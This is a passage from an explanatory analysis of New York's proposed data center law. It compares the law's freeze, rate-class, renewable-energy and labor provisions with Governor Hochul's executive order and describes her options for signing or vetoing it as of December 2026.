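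Neither measure stops a 200 MW project whose developer already has every DEC permit. They differ when the developer has poured the foundations but still needs an air permit for the generators, and DEC had not found the application complete by July 14. The order puts that application on hold. The Act's freeze would not, because it exempts projects under construction. That exemption applies only to the freeze, so the developer would still need to hold a hearing and then wait three months.

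Signing the Act probably wouldn't allow this project to proceed. The Act exempts it from one freeze but doesn't require DEC to issue the permit, so DEC would still have to follow the order. The builder would also need Hochul to amend or withdraw the order, or would have to wait for DPS.

A different 200 MW project, whose application DEC found complete in June but whose developer hasn't started building, would be worse off under the Act. The order lets DEC approve the project, but the Act would bar approval for a year. That developer would lose more if Hochul signs than one whose application is already on hold, since DPS may well need most of 2027 to finish anyway.

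The labor rules have no exemption for work in progress. A contractor halfway through a building could have to raise wages, and it is unclear what would happen to foreign steel the contractor had bought but not used. The bill is also unclear about whether a half-built center is a "new" one that must pay into a community program. Legislators could fix these problems with a few sentences.

### The permanent rules

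The Act's rate rules are its most important difference from the order. Each utility would have to put data centers of 20 MW or more in their own rate class and assign that class all the costs of serving them, including new equipment. It couldn't raise other customers' fixed charges because of them. The bill would also let the PSC require insurance or a guarantee against a data center leaving early.

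The 2030 deadline is late, given that the PSC expects staff recommendations on data center costs by February 2027. But the Act would also bar the PSC from approving any rate change that a utility requests after the signing unless the request includes the new class, so a utility that wanted to raise its rates in 2027 would have to include the class in that request.

The Act goes beyond charging for wires by requiring the PSC to make large data centers pay for any increase in power prices they cause, and to recalculate the amount every year. In the earlier invented example, they would pay the extra $180 million. The Act gives no method for calculating the increase. PJM's market monitor has shown one way to do it, but companies would dispute the assumptions each year, possibly in court.

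The renewable energy targets would apply to existing data centers as well as new ones. If a 200 MW center ran at full power all year and met its target with solar farms that averaged 15 percent of their capacity, a rough figure for New York, it would need:

- From 2030: 200 MW × 1/3 ÷ 0.15 = about 444 MW of solar
- From 2040: 200 MW × 0.9 ÷ 0.15 = 1,200 MW of solar

A data center could sign contracts for this power instead of building the farms itself. The bill doesn't require the supply to be new, and the state's definition of renewable energy includes hydropower, so a company might be able to meet its target through a contract with an old dam, without adding any power to the grid. The bill's renewable energy provisions also set no penalty for missing a target.

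Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to generate as much renewable power on site as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". For a large center that might be very little, because a hundred acres of solar panels would supply perhaps 1 percent of what a 200 MW site uses.

The community program would pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in residents' homes, as well as local infrastructure and water protection. The eligible infrastructure includes power lines and noise controls for the data center itself, which the developer might need anyway. The PSC would have to open a case on the program within 90 days. It should not let companies count their ordinary construction costs as community contributions.

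### The case for signing

Gonzalez argues that "Big Tech has benefited from under-regulation" and that companies have written their own rules with little accountability for local effects. Kelles points out that data centers below 50 MW can still do significant economic and environmental harm, and that the order asks DPS only to consider ways of protecting customers, while the Act requires separate rates.

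She also wanted a broader study that covered electronic waste, farmland and public health. The PSC has since added farmland to its draft scope, so that part of her July comparison is out of date. Electronic waste still seems worth studying, since companies replace AI chips much more often than buildings.

Earthjustice wants a special rate for large loads and wants the state to leave "no gaps" that would let developers bring projects online. The PSC can create that rate without the Act, but it could decide not to or take too long.

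The difference matters to campaigners in Rockland County, where DataBank's expansion in Orangeburg is too small for the order. The Act would cover it if the whole site reaches 20 MW and construction hasn't started. In August, county officials, state lawmakers and activists there called on Hochul to sign the Act, according to News 12's *Calls grow in Rockland for Gov. Hochul to sign Responsible Data Center* (2026).

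Unlike the order, the Act could affect machines already running near Seneca Lake. Vulcan's 107 MW mine there would probably count as a data center because the company has asked for grid power. If it does, it would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030.

### Are the mandates unworkable?

In a June memo, the Business Council's Ken Pokalsky called mandates in the Act "unworkable" and predicted "significant adverse economic development impacts", Inside Climate News reported. The quoted parts of the memo don't identify the mandates.

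Most of the bill's requirements look workable. Developers already hold public hearings and pay prevailing wages on some projects, and other states have written special rates for large customers. Nadeau, the pipe trades leader, had good reason to accept everything but the freeze, because the labor rules would make it harder for nonunion contractors to win work by paying lower wages.

The critics have a better case on three points. It will be difficult and contentious to work out how much of a price increase is due to data centers. The 1 MW threshold for efficiency goals could cover a hospital's servers, which have little to do with the problem legislators set out to solve. And the bill requires every water company and municipal water system to file a special rate for large data centers, apparently even where nobody has proposed building one.

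The renewable targets are harder to judge. A company that can buy existing hydropower may find them easy to meet, while one that has to finance 1,200 MW of solar may decide to build in another state. The total cost depends on rules the PSC hasn't written.

The Act would also have DEC prepare a statewide study on many of the same subjects as the one DPS is already preparing under the order. The state could use the same measurements for both studies, but the agencies would still have to run two comment periods and two sets of hearings.

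### Why a law would outlast the order

Hochul or any later governor can amend or revoke the order at any time, without a vote or a hearing. Repealing the Act would require another bill, passed by both houses and either signed by the governor or enacted over a veto. Hochul's new term runs until the end of 2030, so the 2035 and 2040 renewable targets would come due under her successors, who couldn't cancel them alone.

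A law would also be easier to defend in court than the order, because the Legislature can change the permit deadlines it wrote, while a governor may not be able to. A company could still challenge the Act by claiming vested rights or a burden on interstate commerce.

This permanence has limits. The Act's freeze would last only a year, so the order could keep a 200 MW project waiting longer. Legislators can also weaken a law later, as they did with the state's climate law in the 2026 budget, though they would have to do so by a recorded vote.

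### Hochul's three choices

If Hochul signed the bill as written, the 20 MW freeze would begin that day. Her order would remain in force, and a project above 50 MW would have to satisfy both. She would also accept the narrow research exemption she criticized in July.

A veto would leave the order as the state's only data center moratorium. The June majorities were just large enough to override a veto, but Hochul could issue one in the last days of the year, leaving almost no time to respond before the Legislature's term ends on December 31. Unfinished bills expire then, so legislators would have to start again in January. A late veto would still anger legislators in her own party just before she negotiates a budget with them.

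Hochul's third choice is to sign the bill after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders, which is common in Albany. They settle the amendments privately, she signs the original bill, and the Legislature passes the amendments early the next year. She did this in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models. Until the amendments pass, the original text is the law, so a 30 MW project could be frozen for weeks even if the final version exempted it.

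This is the most likely outcome, because her staff said in July that the bill needed more negotiation and both sponsors have stayed on good terms with her. The obvious changes would be a wider exemption for hospitals and universities and a single statewide study. She might also ask for a 50 MW threshold or ask to remove the freeze, since her order already provides one. Removing the freeze would make little difference for the biggest projects, but DEC could then keep approving those between 20 and 50 MW.

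### Where the bill stands

The Act was still unsigned on December 2, 2026, when Dalban reported that it was on its way to Hochul's desk. No report of a decision had appeared by December 5. Hochul's op-ed the day before had encouraged Earthjustice to think she would sign.

The delay is not a bad sign for supporters. Hughes (2026) reports in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that Hochul's office usually asks the Legislature to send bills in batches, and that she often leaves the most contentious ones until late in the year. On November 23 she finished a batch of 61, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark 2026, *Full list*). The Act was evidently not among them.

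Governor Hochul might not decide on the bill until January if the Legislature delivers it late, although Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* gave December as the deadline. She normally has ten days after delivery, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if she does nothing. After the Legislature's final adjournment, she has 30 days, and the bill dies if she does nothing. She vetoed a wrongful death bill on January 30, 2023, almost eight months after the Legislature passed it.

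Supporters have urged Hochul to sign the bill since before she issued the order. More than 100 groups, including the NAACP's state conference, did so in a letter on July 13, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026). Legislators toured proposed sites in August. After Hochul won re-election in November, Gonzalez argued that the results strengthened the case for more safeguards, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). The results could equally support the order, since that was the policy Hochul had adopted when she won.

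On December 2, Gonzalez joined more than 100 people at the rally, which organizers had planned to hold outside the governor's Manhattan office. The bill's freeze would take effect the day Hochul signed it, so a developer with a project between 20 and 50 MW should check the bill's status on the Legislature's website before relying on the order's higher threshold.
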